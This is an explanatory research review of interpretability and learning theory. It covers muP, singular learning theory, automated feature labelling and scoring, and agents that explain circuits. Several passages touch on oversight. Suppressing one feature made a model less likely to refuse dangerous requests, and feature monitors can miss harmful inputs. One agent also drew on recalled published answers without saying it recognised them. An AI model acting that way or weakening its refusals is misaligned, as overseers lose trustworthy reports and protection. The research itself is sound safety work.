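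To use µP, a lab applies these scaling rules to its large model, tunes a narrow version of it and copies the settings to the large one. For the hidden layers of a network trained with Adam, a common optimizer, the rule is to divide the learning rate by the factor by which the width increases. *Tensor Programs V* tuned a 40-million-parameter network of width 256 and copied its settings to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters and width 4,096, so the hidden layers received a sixteenth of the learning rate. Tuning used 7% as much compute as the full training run. The resulting model did better overall than the published GPT-3 of its size and about as well as one twice as large. It also used a different form of attention and higher numerical precision, so the tuning may not account for all of the improvement.

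But the derivation does not explain the whole training run. µP assumes that a weight update lines up with a layer's inputs more closely than the existing weights do, by a ratio that grows with the square root of the width. In *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) measured this ratio while training language models. The assumption held only briefly at the start of training, and then the ratio fell to about one at every width. From then on, a wide network needs updates as large relative to its weights as a narrow network does, but µP prescribes smaller ones.

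Engineers had already found that learning rates transfer well under µP only when it is combined with a particular form of weight decay. Kosson and colleagues explain why. This form of weight decay keeps its strength when µP lowers the learning rate, and after a while it cancels µP's scaling. They also got most of µP's benefit by raising the learning rate more gradually at the start of the run. So for most of training, the recipe works for a different reason from the one given in its derivation.

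*Tensor Programs V* leaves a question open. A narrow network must be large enough to have the same best settings as a wide one but still perform noticeably worse, or nobody would need the wide one. Experiments show that such networks exist. Simon and colleagues accept that the theory doesn't fully account for this, because it describes the infinite-width limit and not how soon the best settings stop changing as width grows.

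### What these forecasts leave out

A lab that knows its coding assistant's future loss and best learning rate can't predict from them what the assistant will try to do on live servers. The parenthesis models were almost equally accurate in training but followed different rules. Loss also doesn't determine whether a model will be worth running. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though its technical gains were in line with scaling laws.

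Simon and colleagues expect learning mechanics to be "too low-level to answer important questions of semantic meaning" without help. Functions that carry meaning are hard to write as equations, and their example is a function that tells dogs from cats by their pixels. They add a psychology of deep learning to its physics and biology. This psychology covers a model's goals and is the level furthest from learning mechanics. Defining a feature mathematically is one of their open problems, so a theory that predicts which features a network will learn still lacks a definition of what it should predict.

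No current theory predicts a model's aims, or even much simpler properties, as Biderman and colleagues' examples show. Suppose a developer wants an image generator to show women in each profession at the rate found in employment statistics. Training on data with the same proportions doesn't achieve this, and nobody knows which proportions would. Predicting before training which passages a large model will memorize is also an open problem. Researchers found that partly trained versions of the model predicted this better than smaller, fully trained models, but still not well enough. Researchers also had to discover through experiments, rather than derive from theory, that training on a narrow bad habit can make a model misbehave in unrelated settings, which is called emergent misalignment.

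### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, is an attempt to derive the structure of what a network learns from the mathematics of learning. Its main quantity is λ, the measure of complexity in the formula that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use to compare a simple solution with an accurate one. In a model with a single weight w, λ describes how the range of values w can take depends on ε, a small upper limit on the error. If the error is w², w can lie between −√ε and √ε, a range proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the error is w⁴, the range is proportional to ε^(1/4), which is much wider when ε is small, and λ is 1/4. The formula favours solutions with a low λ because their weights have more room to vary without raising the error much.

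The formula gives the number of examples at which one solution replaces another. Suppose the accurate solution's error is 0.001 lower than the simple solution's and its λ is 10 higher. After n examples, the lower error counts for 0.001n in its favor and the higher λ counts for 10 log n against it. The formula therefore favors the simple solution until about 117,000 examples and the accurate one after that. Theorists call such a switch a phase transition.

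Researchers in developmental interpretability look for similar switches in real training runs by estimating λ at successive checkpoints and checking whether its changes coincide with new structures inside the model. Hoogland and colleagues did this for a two-layer language model with about three million parameters, and found that periods of change in λ matched changes in the model's internal structure and outputs. Researchers have also estimated λ for much larger models.

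However, these describe training in progress and do not yet forecast where it will end. The formula can only compare solutions already identified. To predict whether training will favour a misaligned aim, a researcher would need the error and λ of both the aligned and the misaligned solution, and so far the way to get these is to train a model and study it. Researchers therefore need the kind of finding that interpretability produces before they can use singular learning theory to address this question, which is what makes the theory interesting for safety.

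### The physics and the biology

Simon and colleagues regard singular learning theorists as allies who pursue the same goal with different tools, and they propose a similar alliance with interpretability researchers as a whole. In their view, interpretability is mostly qualitative and relies on human judgement because meaning is hard to express in equations, while learning mechanics is quantitative but can't be used to determine what a feature means.

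Interpretability researchers could use a theory of training to determine when their working assumptions hold. Simon and colleagues list four: features correspond to directions in activation space, circuits sit in identifiable parts of the network, only a small fraction of features and circuits matter for any one input, and complex computations are made up of simpler ones. An agent that labels sparse-autoencoder features relies on at least the assumptions about directions and sparsity, because they are built into its tools. If those assumptions fail in some kind of network, the agent may still produce plausible labels.

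Studying a training run can also correct a description of the finished model. Biderman and colleagues give the example of neurons that respond to a single class of input, which once looked like a promising way to interpret image classifiers. These neurons turned out to harm performance, and later work found that they were left over from early training. An agent inspecting the finished network could have labelled each of these neurons correctly and still misled its users about how the network classifies images.

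Interpretability gives theorists phenomena to explain, and it can also show them how data shapes what a network learns. Much of classical theory assumed very simple data, whereas interpretability researchers often find a clear connection between the structure of the data and the mechanism a network learns. One experiment can combine the two kinds of work. Chen and colleagues noticed that language models develop an internal representation of syntax quite suddenly, shortly before their grammar improves. They changed the training to shift when this structure appeared, and confirmed that it led to the improvement. They needed interpretability to find the structure, but they could only establish what it did by controlling training.

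Simon and colleagues hope that learning mechanics will do for interpretability what evolution did for biology, by explaining how the structures that researchers find came to exist. On this view, agents would speed up the work of finding and describing those structures but could not replace a theory of how training produces them. That theory is still largely a plan. A forecast of a model's aims would have to connect the training setup to internal structures, and those structures to behaviour in new situations. The examples so far cover only small parts of this chain, in small models.

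### If AI understands itself first

Simon and colleagues also respond to the objection that AI will understand itself before people do by arguing that theory is already useful and will become more so. Scaling laws and µP support this, even though neither is fully explained. This is a reason to do theory now, but a sceptic can accept it and still expect AI to do the remaining theoretical work.

Simon and colleagues expect breakthroughs to come from people working with AI, not from AI alone. That looks less secure than it did in April, because AI systems advanced quickly in mathematics during 2026 and learning mechanics is meant to be a mathematical theory. But the work also requires experiments, and Simon and colleagues describe the field as an increasingly empirical science. The mathematics of µP was sound, for example, but researchers found by measuring real networks that its assumptions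 stopped holding soon after the start of training. The need for experiments doesn't guarantee people a role, because an AI system could run them too, and the speed and low cost that Simon and colleagues count in the field's favour would make them easier to automate.

Their point about oversight applies no matter who discovers the theory. If an AI system produced a theory of generalization and used it to forecast that its successor would be safe, a lab would need a way to check the forecast without trusting the system. People could test a quantitative theory by training small models and comparing the results with its predictions, even if they couldn't follow every step of the derivation. But to decide whether success on small models justified relying on the theory for a much larger one, they would need to understand its assumptions.

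## Whether automated feature labels predict a model's behaviour on new inputs

A feature label is a prediction that anyone can check without a theory of training. If an agent labels a feature "boats and ports", the feature should be active when the model reads about a ferry and inactive when it reads about a bicycle. This prediction covers only a single feature within one model. A lab needs far more to predict what its coding assistant will do on live servers, but if labels failed at this simpler task, there would be little reason to trust agents with harder questions.

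### How researchers score a label

OpenAI started the practice in 2023, when Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 explain the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes how GPT-4 read passages on which a neuron was active and wrote a short explanation of what they had in common. GPT-4 then simulated the neuron by predicting, from the explanation alone, how strongly the neuron would respond to each token of a passage. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall in step and 0 if they are unrelated.

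Here is an invented example with a six-word sentence and two possible labels:

| | The | ferry | left | the | harbour | early | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | |
| Predicted from "boats and ports" | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0.93 |
| Predicted from "ports" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0.88 |

The second label misses ferries altogether but loses only 0.05, because the strongest activations dominate the correlation.

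In 2024, the labs moved from neurons to the features of sparse autoencoders. Anthropic labelled features of Claude 3 Sonnet in a similar way. OpenAI, which trained autoencoders on GPT-4, and Google DeepMind, which trained them on the open Gemma 2 models, also labelled features automatically. Simulation became expensive with millions of features, and Paulo and colleagues put its cheapest form at $3,600 per 100,000 features. They also objected that researchers usually simulated only passages on which the feature was active. A typical feature is active in fewer than 0.01% of contexts, so a good label mainly has to rule out contexts where the feature is inactive.

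A test called detection takes less compute. A language model reads the label and a shuffled set of texts, and guesses whether the feature is active in each text. If there are 12 active and 12 silent texts, and the model gets 10 of the active ones and 9 of the silent ones right, its accuracy is 19/24, or 79%, against 50% for guessing. Some researchers instead report an F1 score, which combines precision (10 of the 13 texts the model called active really were) with recall (it found 10 of the 12 active texts). Here F1 is 0.80. But F1 overrates vague labels. If a label is so broad that the model calls all 24 texts active, its accuracy is 50% but its F1 is still 0.67.

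In a variant called fuzzing, the model sees texts with some words marked and judges whether the marks fall on the words that activate the feature. When Paulo and colleagues compared scores with human ratings, fuzzing had the highest correlation, at 0.69, against 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. They estimate that writing a million labels would cost about $200 and scoring them by detection would cost nearly $6,000.

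The labels also depend on which examples the labelling model is given. When it was given only the texts that activated a feature most strongly, it wrote concise labels that fitted those texts but not the ones that activated the feature more weakly. Labels based on examples from the whole range covered more but were sometimes too broad to be informative. A researcher who both writes and scores labels on the strongest examples will not notice that the labels fail on weaker ones.

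In detection tests, labels can predict activity on sampled text quite well when the units they describe are sparse. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) measured an average accuracy of 0.90 for 200 features sampled from Gemma 2 2B, testing each on 50 texts that activated it and 50 that didn't. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) applied a similar test to individual neurons, with 10 texts of each kind. Neurons in an ordinary language model scored 0.605, while those in an equally accurate model that lets only a few neurons be active at a time scored 0.866.

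### Agents that test their own labels

Agents can choose new inputs instead of relying on a fixed set of examples. *FIND* (2023), the MIT group's first benchmark for such agents, included numerical functions, string operations and artificial neurons. Some functions had added noise or irregular behaviour over part of the range. The agents usually found the overall pattern but missed the irregular parts, probably because they tried too few inputs there. Their accuracy improved significantly when the researchers gave them relevant inputs to start from. The researchers concluded that the language models of the time were unlikely, on their own, to automate even high-level interpretability reliably.

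Those results are three years old, but a benchmark with known answers is still valuable because nobody knows the correct labels for real features. The group's next agent, MAIA (2024), generated and edited images to see what each of the real neurons it studied in vision models responded to.

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses an agent to explain SAE features in language models. The agent starts with four explanations of a feature, writes text to test each one, and accepts, rejects or refines it according to the feature's activations. One feature's public label was "English negative contractions using 'n't'". The agent tried "won't" and "don't", neither of which activated the feature, and narrowed the label to "can't".

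Han and colleagues compared the agent's labels with one-shot labels by the same model, GPT-5, on ten features in each of four layers of three models. They scored how well each label predicted the feature's activity on held-out text, and whether new text written from the label activated the feature. In the deepest layer tested in GPT-OSS-20b, the agent's labels scored 0.68 on held-out text and 0.67 on new text, compared with 0.52 and 0.12 for one-shot labels. One-shot labels could therefore do passably on existing text while being nearly useless for writing new text that activated the feature. The agent's advantage was smaller in one layer of Qwen3-4b, where the score on new text rose only from 0.12 to 0.23 and the score on held-out text stayed at 0.65. With ten features per layer, no single figure is very reliable.

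The agent built by Marin-Llobet and Ferrando adds a search for features worth explaining. In its discovery loop, it compares activations on groups of prompts, such as prompts in different languages, to find features that are more active on one group. The search is deliberately permissive, and for the Romance languages it produced 2,453 candidates, of which a language model kept 18. In the explanation loop, the agent runs its test of 12 positives and 12 controls on several competing hypotheses, ranks them by their average position on the seven measures, and stops after a fixed number of rounds, for example five. If two very different labels do about equally well, it reports both and flags the feature as polysemantic.

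To measure the gain from revision, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando ranked each feature's original one-shot label against the refined labels from up to four rounds. They counted how often a refined label came first:

| Model writing the labels | Features | Original label first | A refined label first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 36.6% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 16.7% | 83.3% |
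| Five equally good labels, ranked by chance | | 20% | 80% |

The last row is not in the paper, but the other rows should be read against it. The original label competes with up to four revised labels, so it would usually lose even if revision did nothing to improve them. Gemini's result is almost exactly what chance would produce, and Claude's revised labels came first for 50 of 60 features, compared with 48 expected by chance. With GPT-4o mini, the original did considerably better than chance, which suggests that a typical revision made the label worse. Some runs may have stopped before the fourth round, which would slightly reduce how often a revised label would win by chance, but these figures are still weak evidence that revision helps. A better test would compare only the original and final labels, on text the agent had not used. Han and colleagues' comparison on held-out text is closer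 to this, though much smaller.

The agent's tests are also small. Of its 24 prompts, the detection measure uses only five active and five silent ones. With so few, the choice of prompts can affect the ranking more than the difference between two labels does. For example, two of the refined labels for the informal French feature have nearly the same meaning, that it detects French colloquial phrases and syntax in informal discussion of technology and troubleshooting. The predicted positives activated the feature far more than the controls did on the prompts written for one label, but slightly less on the prompts written for the other.

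The evidence for the discovery loop is better. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando ran it on a small model in which most weights are zero and other researchers had already identified four neurons that handle closing quotation marks. The agent found two of the four in under two minutes, compared with about a day for a person. One of the two it missed responds to both kinds of quotation mark, so its activity did not distinguish the groups of prompts the agent was given. When the explanation loop labelled the top neurons for 14 kinds of Python syntax, its predictions were right 75% of the time on average and better than chance for 12 of the 14 kinds.

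Marin-Llobet and Ferrando say that the agent writes weaker tests for abstract and context-dependent features, which are probably the ones a safety team cares about most. Cost is less of an obstacle. Refining a label with GPT-4o mini took 13 model calls and cost about $0.006, 34 times as much as a one-shot label. At that price, refining labels for the 30 million features Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet would cost about $180,000.

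### What the sampled texts miss

Half the texts in a typical detection test activate the feature, whereas almost no ordinary text does. Suppose a feature is active in 100 of a million texts, and its label is right for 90% of active texts and 90% of silent ones. Using the label to predict where the feature is active would correctly pick out 90 texts and wrongly pick out almost 100,000. Even a perfect score on 50 silent texts would not rule this problem out, because a label that wrongly picks out 2% of silent texts would pass all 50 about a third of the time and still produce about 20,000 false alarms in the million. Agents use matched controls, which are harder than random texts, so a label's error rate on ordinary text should be lower than on the controls, but 12 controls are too few to establish a rate anywhere near 0.01%.

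A feature can also fail to activate on text that fits its label. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for this without using labels. They gave a language model 15 texts that activated a feature, asked it for ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts activated the feature. Of 1,347 features in Gemma 2 2B with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 responded to a fifth or fewer. Poor-quality new texts do not explain the failures. Human judges compared 62 of the texts that had failed to activate a feature with that feature's real examples and called 79% of them indistinguishable, versus 83% of genuine examples.

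About 6% of the well-labelled features were unreliable in this way, a small share that still matters for safety. If a feature labelled "harmful requests" responds to only some harmful requests, a lab that monitors the feature will miss the rest, and the lab could not tell this from the label's score. Tian and colleagues also found that average sensitivity fell as autoencoders grew wider, so using a wider autoencoder does not solve the problem.

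They had to leave out features that were active too rarely to supply 15 examples and features that did not respond to shortened versions of their own examples. This left 2,061 of the 10,000 features they sampled. Other labelling studies have the same gap. In one Gemma 2 9B autoencoder with 131,000 features per layer, Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of the features were never active in ten million tokens of text, though the share fell when they used longer passages. An agent has no examples to start from when labelling a feature that is never active.

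The autoencoder itself may miss rare features. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, and trained four kinds of autoencoder on them. All four accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. The best recovered 43%, almost all of them common ones. Real models are different, but this suggests that a list of labelled features may leave out those that respond to unusual triggers. Live servers might be such a trigger for the coding assistant if its training data hardly mentioned them.

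### From a feature's activity to the model's behaviour

Even a label that perfectly predicts when a feature is active may not predict how the feature affects the model's behaviour. A feature that is active on requests for server passwords might make the model refuse, make it comply, or have no effect. Detection tests cannot distinguish these cases because they measure only the feature's activity.

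Paulo and colleagues found that some features are easier to describe by their effects on the model's output than by the texts that activate them. One feature in Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words related to reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple pattern, and a label based on those texts scored only 0.6 on detection. To score how well labels describe effects, they strengthened a feature while the model generated text, then measured how much the resulting text raised the probability that another model assigned to the label. Features with high fuzzing scores tended to do slightly worse on this test. A lab that looked only at the labels with the best fuzzing scores would therefore tend to miss some of the features whose effects are easiest to describe.

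Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent can run such interventions, but by default it does not use them in its ranking. In one demonstration, a user asked for a feature related to explosives. The agent found a candidate and strongly suppressed it, and the model became less likely to refuse a dangerous request. The model still refused an unrelated illicit request and answered harmless ones normally. This is a prediction about behaviour within one model, which is much closer to what a safety team needs than a detection score, but it rests on one feature and a handful of prompts.

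Interventions can also leave it uncertain whether a feature's label is accurate. In a standard editing test, researchers replace some feature values in the activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", then check that the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. Ordinary autoencoders scored 0.72 on this test. Korznikov and colleagues also tried autoencoders whose features had to stay close to random directions, which scored 0.73. Because the test uses a trained selection of many features at once, success is weak evidence that any one of them does what its label suggests.

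### Labels for a network that has learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that in many cases, especially in larger models, feature labels for networks with random weights scored about as well as those for trained networks. They trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model then labelled 100 features from each autoencoder, and the researchers scored the labels by fuzzing.

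Labels can predict feature activity even in a random network, because the network still assigns each token a fixed list of numbers. Later layers scramble these numbers but do not erase them, so an autoencoder can learn a feature that responds to the word "ferry". The label "the word ferry" then predicts the feature's activity on new text, although the network has learned nothing about boats. To check that consistent inputs were responsible, Heap and colleagues took a trained model and gave each token new random numbers at every appearance, and the scores fell almost to chance.

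Earlier experiments, by contrast, had found clear differences between trained and random networks. Anthropic researchers saw them in the label scores of single-layer networks in 2023, and another group found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues accept both results. Their own scores for random networks were also relatively low in small models, and the gap between random and trained networks closed as the models grew. They suspect that chess is different because important chess concepts need not be rare, whereas a word such as "serendipitous" is both rare and meaningful, which gives an autoencoder something to find even in an untrained network.

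Heap and colleagues object to relying on average scores, but they do not claim that autoencoders find nothing of interest in trained models. Another of their measurements, whether each feature responded to a single token or to many different ones, does distinguish trained networks from random ones. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract concepts. In random networks, features at every depth responded to only one or a few tokens. A safety team could use this measure to set aside labels that merely name a word, though a feature that responds to many tokens is not necessarily abstract.

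Korznikov and colleagues found a related problem in trained models by restricting the autoencoder. Features held near random directions scored 0.87 on detection, close to the 0.90 of ordinary features. But the directions could still turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves a lot of room for learning in a space of more than 2,000 dimensions. In a stricter version, the researchers fixed at random which patterns each feature would respond to, and only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. Autoencoders that learn their features therefore do get better labels, but a high average score is poor evidence of how much they have learned. Chance also affects ordinary autoencoders, since two trained on the same model from different seeds find partly different features.

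Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing trained models with randomized ones. A lab would train a second autoencoder on an untrained copy of its model and label those features too. Labels that appear equally often in both sets probably reflect the text or the architecture. The other labels are more likely to reflect something the model learned, and an agent could then test what the features with those labels do.

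## Whether agents explain circuits by experiment or by recall and guesswork

Finding out what a feature does requires intervening on the model, and explaining a circuit requires doing this for many components. A circuit explanation gives each component a role and describes how the components carry out a task together. A correct explanation supports predictions that a feature label doesn't, such as which answer the model will give with a certain attention head disabled. But an agent can write a plausible explanation without learning anything from its experiments, by recalling what it has read about the circuit or guessing how a model would do the task.

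### Finding the components

Programs already do much of the work of finding circuits, which has to happen before anyone can explain them. ACDC, from 2023, goes through a model's connections and removes those it can patch without much effect on the output, which takes many runs of the model. Edge attribution patching is faster because it estimates the effects of all the patches from gradients. For example, if a patch would raise the signal on a connection by 0.5, and the gradient of the right answer's score is -2 per unit of that signal, the estimated effect is a fall of 1 in the score. The estimate can be wrong when the effect isn't proportional to the size of the change. A later version, EAP-IG, reduces this error by averaging gradients from several points between the original and altered inputs. *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, compares ways of finding circuits by how precisely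 and concisely they recover the causal pathways.

Anthropic's attribution graphs, from March 2025, trace how a model gets from a particular prompt to its response, with features as the intermediate steps. Anthropic used them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that the model used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages (Willison, 2025). Its researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they took their published examples from these successes. So even specialists with good tools could not satisfactorily explain most of the responses they studied.

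### Six published circuits

In March 2026, Haklay and colleagues tested only the explaining step, comparing their agent's explanations with six published by human researchers. Two of these cover the "Mary and John" task, or indirect object identification, one in GPT-2 Small and one in another small model, Pythia-160M. The other four cover tasks in which a model has to name a year later than a given one, complete an acronym, name an object's colour, or identify which object is in which box. The circuits range from 8 to 64 attention heads.

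The instructions required the agent to run patching experiments, and it made 6,382 tool calls over three runs of every task. Claude Opus 4.1 then grouped components with similar functions, using only the agent's written descriptions and evidence. To score the descriptions, GPT-5 matched each one to the published description it most resembled, and the score was how often the match was correct.

They also gave the same Claude model a fixed set of results from all the tools and had it write its explanations in one pass. They chose the prompts for patching at random. Both the agent and this one-shot baseline came fairly close to the published explanations without consistently matching them. Although the agent chose its own experiments, it did no better overall than the baseline on this measure. Han and colleagues' agent, by contrast, had a clear advantage in labelling features.

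The scoring may be too coarse to reveal an advantage. GPT-5 only had to choose from a list of two to seven published descriptions. In the task about years, one group consists entirely of attention heads and the other entirely of MLPs, the parts of a transformer that process each position in the text separately. GPT-5 could therefore have correctly matched a vague description that reflected only the type of component.

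One of the agent's reports, on head 9.9 (head 9 in layer 9) of GPT-2 Small, contains findings that don't count toward this score. In the published account, this head is a "name mover" that copies the recipient's name to the end of the sentence. The agent tried verbs other than giving, sentences with three people, and companies in place of people. It concluded that the head picks out the person who is not acting, but does not do the same for companies. This conclusion goes beyond the published label by predicting how the head behaves on new inputs.

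In the same report, the agent also concludes that the head carries information about sentence structure rather than about particular names. This is hard to reconcile with the agent's finding that the head's output strongly favours the name it attends to. Neither the extra prediction nor the inconsistency affects the score.

### Published answers that may be wrong

When an agent disagrees with a published explanation, the explanation may be wrong. Other researchers had described head 2.6 of Pythia-160M as a previous-token head, which attends to the word or word fragment just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this pattern, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The head may still behave as described on sentences about Mary and John, but anyone who used its name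 to predict its behaviour on other text would be wrong more often than right.

They found a similar problem in the task about boxes, where, according to the published account, 40 heads fetch the right object. On 500 examples, only 12 of the 40 attended most strongly to the right object more than half the time, and one did so in 2% of cases. Another head's output favoured a wrong object from the prompt in 66% of cases. The heads may do the job jointly, so the description could be accurate for the group but not for every head in it. Even so, an agent that accurately described a head that doesn't fit the published account would lose marks.

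### Recall, guessing and noise

Claude Opus 4.1 had also seen at least one of the answers. Haklay and colleagues asked it about the indirect-object circuit by name, without letting it run experiments or search the web. It listed all 16 heads in five of the circuit's six groups and gave their functions, but wrongly added two heads to the group that detects repeated names. GPT-5, which judged the explanations, also recalled the circuit, though less accurately.

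This was easy to miss because Claude never mentioned recognizing the task while analysing the heads, and most of its explanations avoided the original paper's terms. The explanations also didn't match the paper's perfectly, so an imperfect score is not evidence that a model hasn't seen the answers.

An agent can also guess. Claude did not recognize the circuit for the box task, but from one example it proposed that early heads link each object to its box, middle heads store and move this information, and late heads retrieve the right object. This was broadly consistent with the published account. Only a few circuits are well studied and only a few kinds of head are familiar, so an informed guess has a good chance of resembling the published answer.

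To find out how much the experiments mattered, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results before the agent saw them. They randomly shuffled each result, for example by reassigning a head's attention weights to different words, and mixed this with the original:

(1 − α) × original + α × shuffled

With α at 0, the agent receives the true result, and with α at 1, it receives only noise. A system that relied only on memory would do equally well at every level. On the indirect-object task, both the agent and the one-shot baseline did almost as well with α up to 0.7 as they did without noise, but much worse above that, so both used the evidence rather than relying on memory alone.

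The reason moderate noise did so little harm is less clear. If a head gives the right name a weight of 0.87, then at α = 0.7 that name keeps about 0.26, and shuffling may give some other word about 0.61. If this false peak lands somewhere different in each prompt, the right name still stands out across ten prompts. Claude may have recovered the pattern by comparing prompts, or it may have recalled a known pattern from a faint version of it. The researchers leave both possibilities open, and they ran the test on only this task.

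### Swapping weights

Haklay and colleagues also tried a measure that doesn't require a published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. For each pair of heads, they swapped the weights that determine where a head attends and, separately, those that determine what it passes on. They measured how much each swap changed the model's next-token predictions and used the average as the distance between the heads.

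They then checked whether heads in the same group were closer to one another than to heads in other groups. If a head's average distance is a to the rest of its own group and b to the nearest other group, its score is (b − a) divided by the larger of the two. A head with a = 0.2 and b = 0.4 scores 0.5, and a head that is closer to another group scores below zero. The averages were:

| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent's groups | One-shot groups |
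|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Object colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

In all five tasks, the agent's groups were better than random ones but, on average, worse than the published ones. They beat the one-shot groups in only two tasks. The task about years is left out because its attention heads all belong to one group.

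Results varied a lot between runs. In the acronym task, the best grouping by either method scored 0.30, well above the published grouping. A researcher could therefore use the measure to choose the best of several runs without knowing the answer. In four of the five tasks, groupings that scored higher also tended to agree better with the published ones. But the measure covers only which heads belong together, so an agent that grouped the heads correctly but misdescribed what they do would score the same as one that got both right.

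### Circuits with known answers

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues guarded against recall by using circuits that no agent could have read about. They took 84 small transformers that other researchers had built from short programs. A compiler turns each program into a transformer, and further training makes the weights look more natural while keeping each step of the program in a known component. Khan and colleagues traced 163 components back to the programs and wrote down what each one does. They left out the indirect-object task because models may remember it.

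One of these transformers computes, at each position, what fraction of the symbols so far are x's. For c, x, a, it should output 0, 1/2, 1/3. An MLP in the first layer marks each x with a 1 and everything else with a 0. An attention head in the second layer attends equally to all positions so far, which averages the marks and gives the fraction.

Their agent, HYVE, first observes a component, then states a hypothesis and tests it with an intervention. If the test refutes the hypothesis, HYVE tries again, up to three times. For the MLP above, HYVE replaced the MLP's output for an x with its output for another symbol, and the model behaved almost exactly as if the symbol had changed. This confirmed HYVE's hypothesis that the MLP detects x's.

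At the end, HYVE gives each component one of five role tags, describes its role in a sentence, and infers the task of the whole circuit. Khan and colleagues ran it with four language models:

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role tags | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of role descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct task descriptions | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
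| Code that ran without error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The tag scores are less impressive than they look. In this benchmark, every attention head is either an "aggregator" or a "router", and 32 of the 43 are aggregators. Of the 120 MLPs, 72 are "mappers". Someone who knew these proportions could get 64% of the tags right without running anything, by tagging every head an aggregator and every MLP a mapper. HYVE did not have the proportions, so it could not have done this, but 64% is a useful baseline for judging the 79% score. The descriptions are a harder test, and the best average was 0.59, where 0.5 means a partly correct description.

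A correct task description is even weaker evidence that an agent looked inside the model, because HYVE also receives five input-output examples. Anyone who sees (2, 4, 6) become (6, 12, 18) can guess that the model multiplies each number by the length of the list. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, with the same Claude model and information as HYVE but without its prescribed steps. Claude Code intervened on the model under study in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation, and in 4 it inferred the task from the examples without loading the model. It still described the task correctly 77% of the time, as often as HYVE, although its role tags and descriptions were worse.

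HYVE kept most of its score when the researchers removed the testing stage. With Gemini, the share of correct task descriptions fell from 83% to 69%, and the quality of role descriptions fell from 0.59 to 0.53. With GPT-5.4, testing made hardly any difference. The experiments therefore helped some models, but most of the right answers came from observation and plausible inference. Khan and colleagues say an explanation needs a causal test even when the first guess is correct.

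### Where the tests go wrong

The agents seldom made mistakes in forming hypotheses from their observations. One of the researchers judged, for a sample of 17 components, whether each hypothesis followed from what the agent had observed. With GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini, 94% of the hypotheses followed fully.

The plans for testing these explanations were weaker. One plan was to disable the attention head in the x-counting model and see whether the output changed, to test whether the head computes the running fraction. A change would show that the head matters, but not whether it attends equally to all positions or mainly to the x's. One agent wrongly described the head as favouring the x's.

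Human raters scored the plans from 0 to 2. GPT-5.4 averaged 1.71, Gemini 1.41, Claude 1.24 and Qwen 0.71, though the raters agreed only moderately. GPT-5.4 wasted many of its good plans because almost half its code failed to run, while Claude's plans were weaker but its code ran reliably. Many of the failures were ordinary programming mistakes, such as arrays of the wrong shape or positions off by one because the model being studied adds a start marker to its input. Newer models will probably make fewer of these mistakes, but working code won't help if the experiment can't distinguish between competing explanations.

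When HYVE runs out of attempts, it keeps its last hypothesis as a tentative explanation and uses it in the final account. Khan and colleagues therefore want failed and incomplete experiments to stay visible to human reviewers. Repeating the experiments is fairly cheap, since running all 84 circuits cost about $148 with Claude and $34 with Gemini.

### Adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B

The benchmark models are tiny, with about two components per circuit on average, so Khan and colleagues also tried HYVE on a normally trained model, Llama-3-8B. They tested it on a circuit that other researchers had recently identified, which completes sums such as A + B + C. The paper describing that circuit appeared after the agents' reported training cutoff, which makes recall less likely.

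The researchers chose ten components and used their own interventions to determine each one's role. Five are attention heads that carry the three numbers to the final position. The logit lens reads a component's output as if it were the model's final answer. Under it, four of the five later components look important, but the model can do without them. Disabling the MLP with the strongest logit lens signal lowered accuracy from 100% to 99%.

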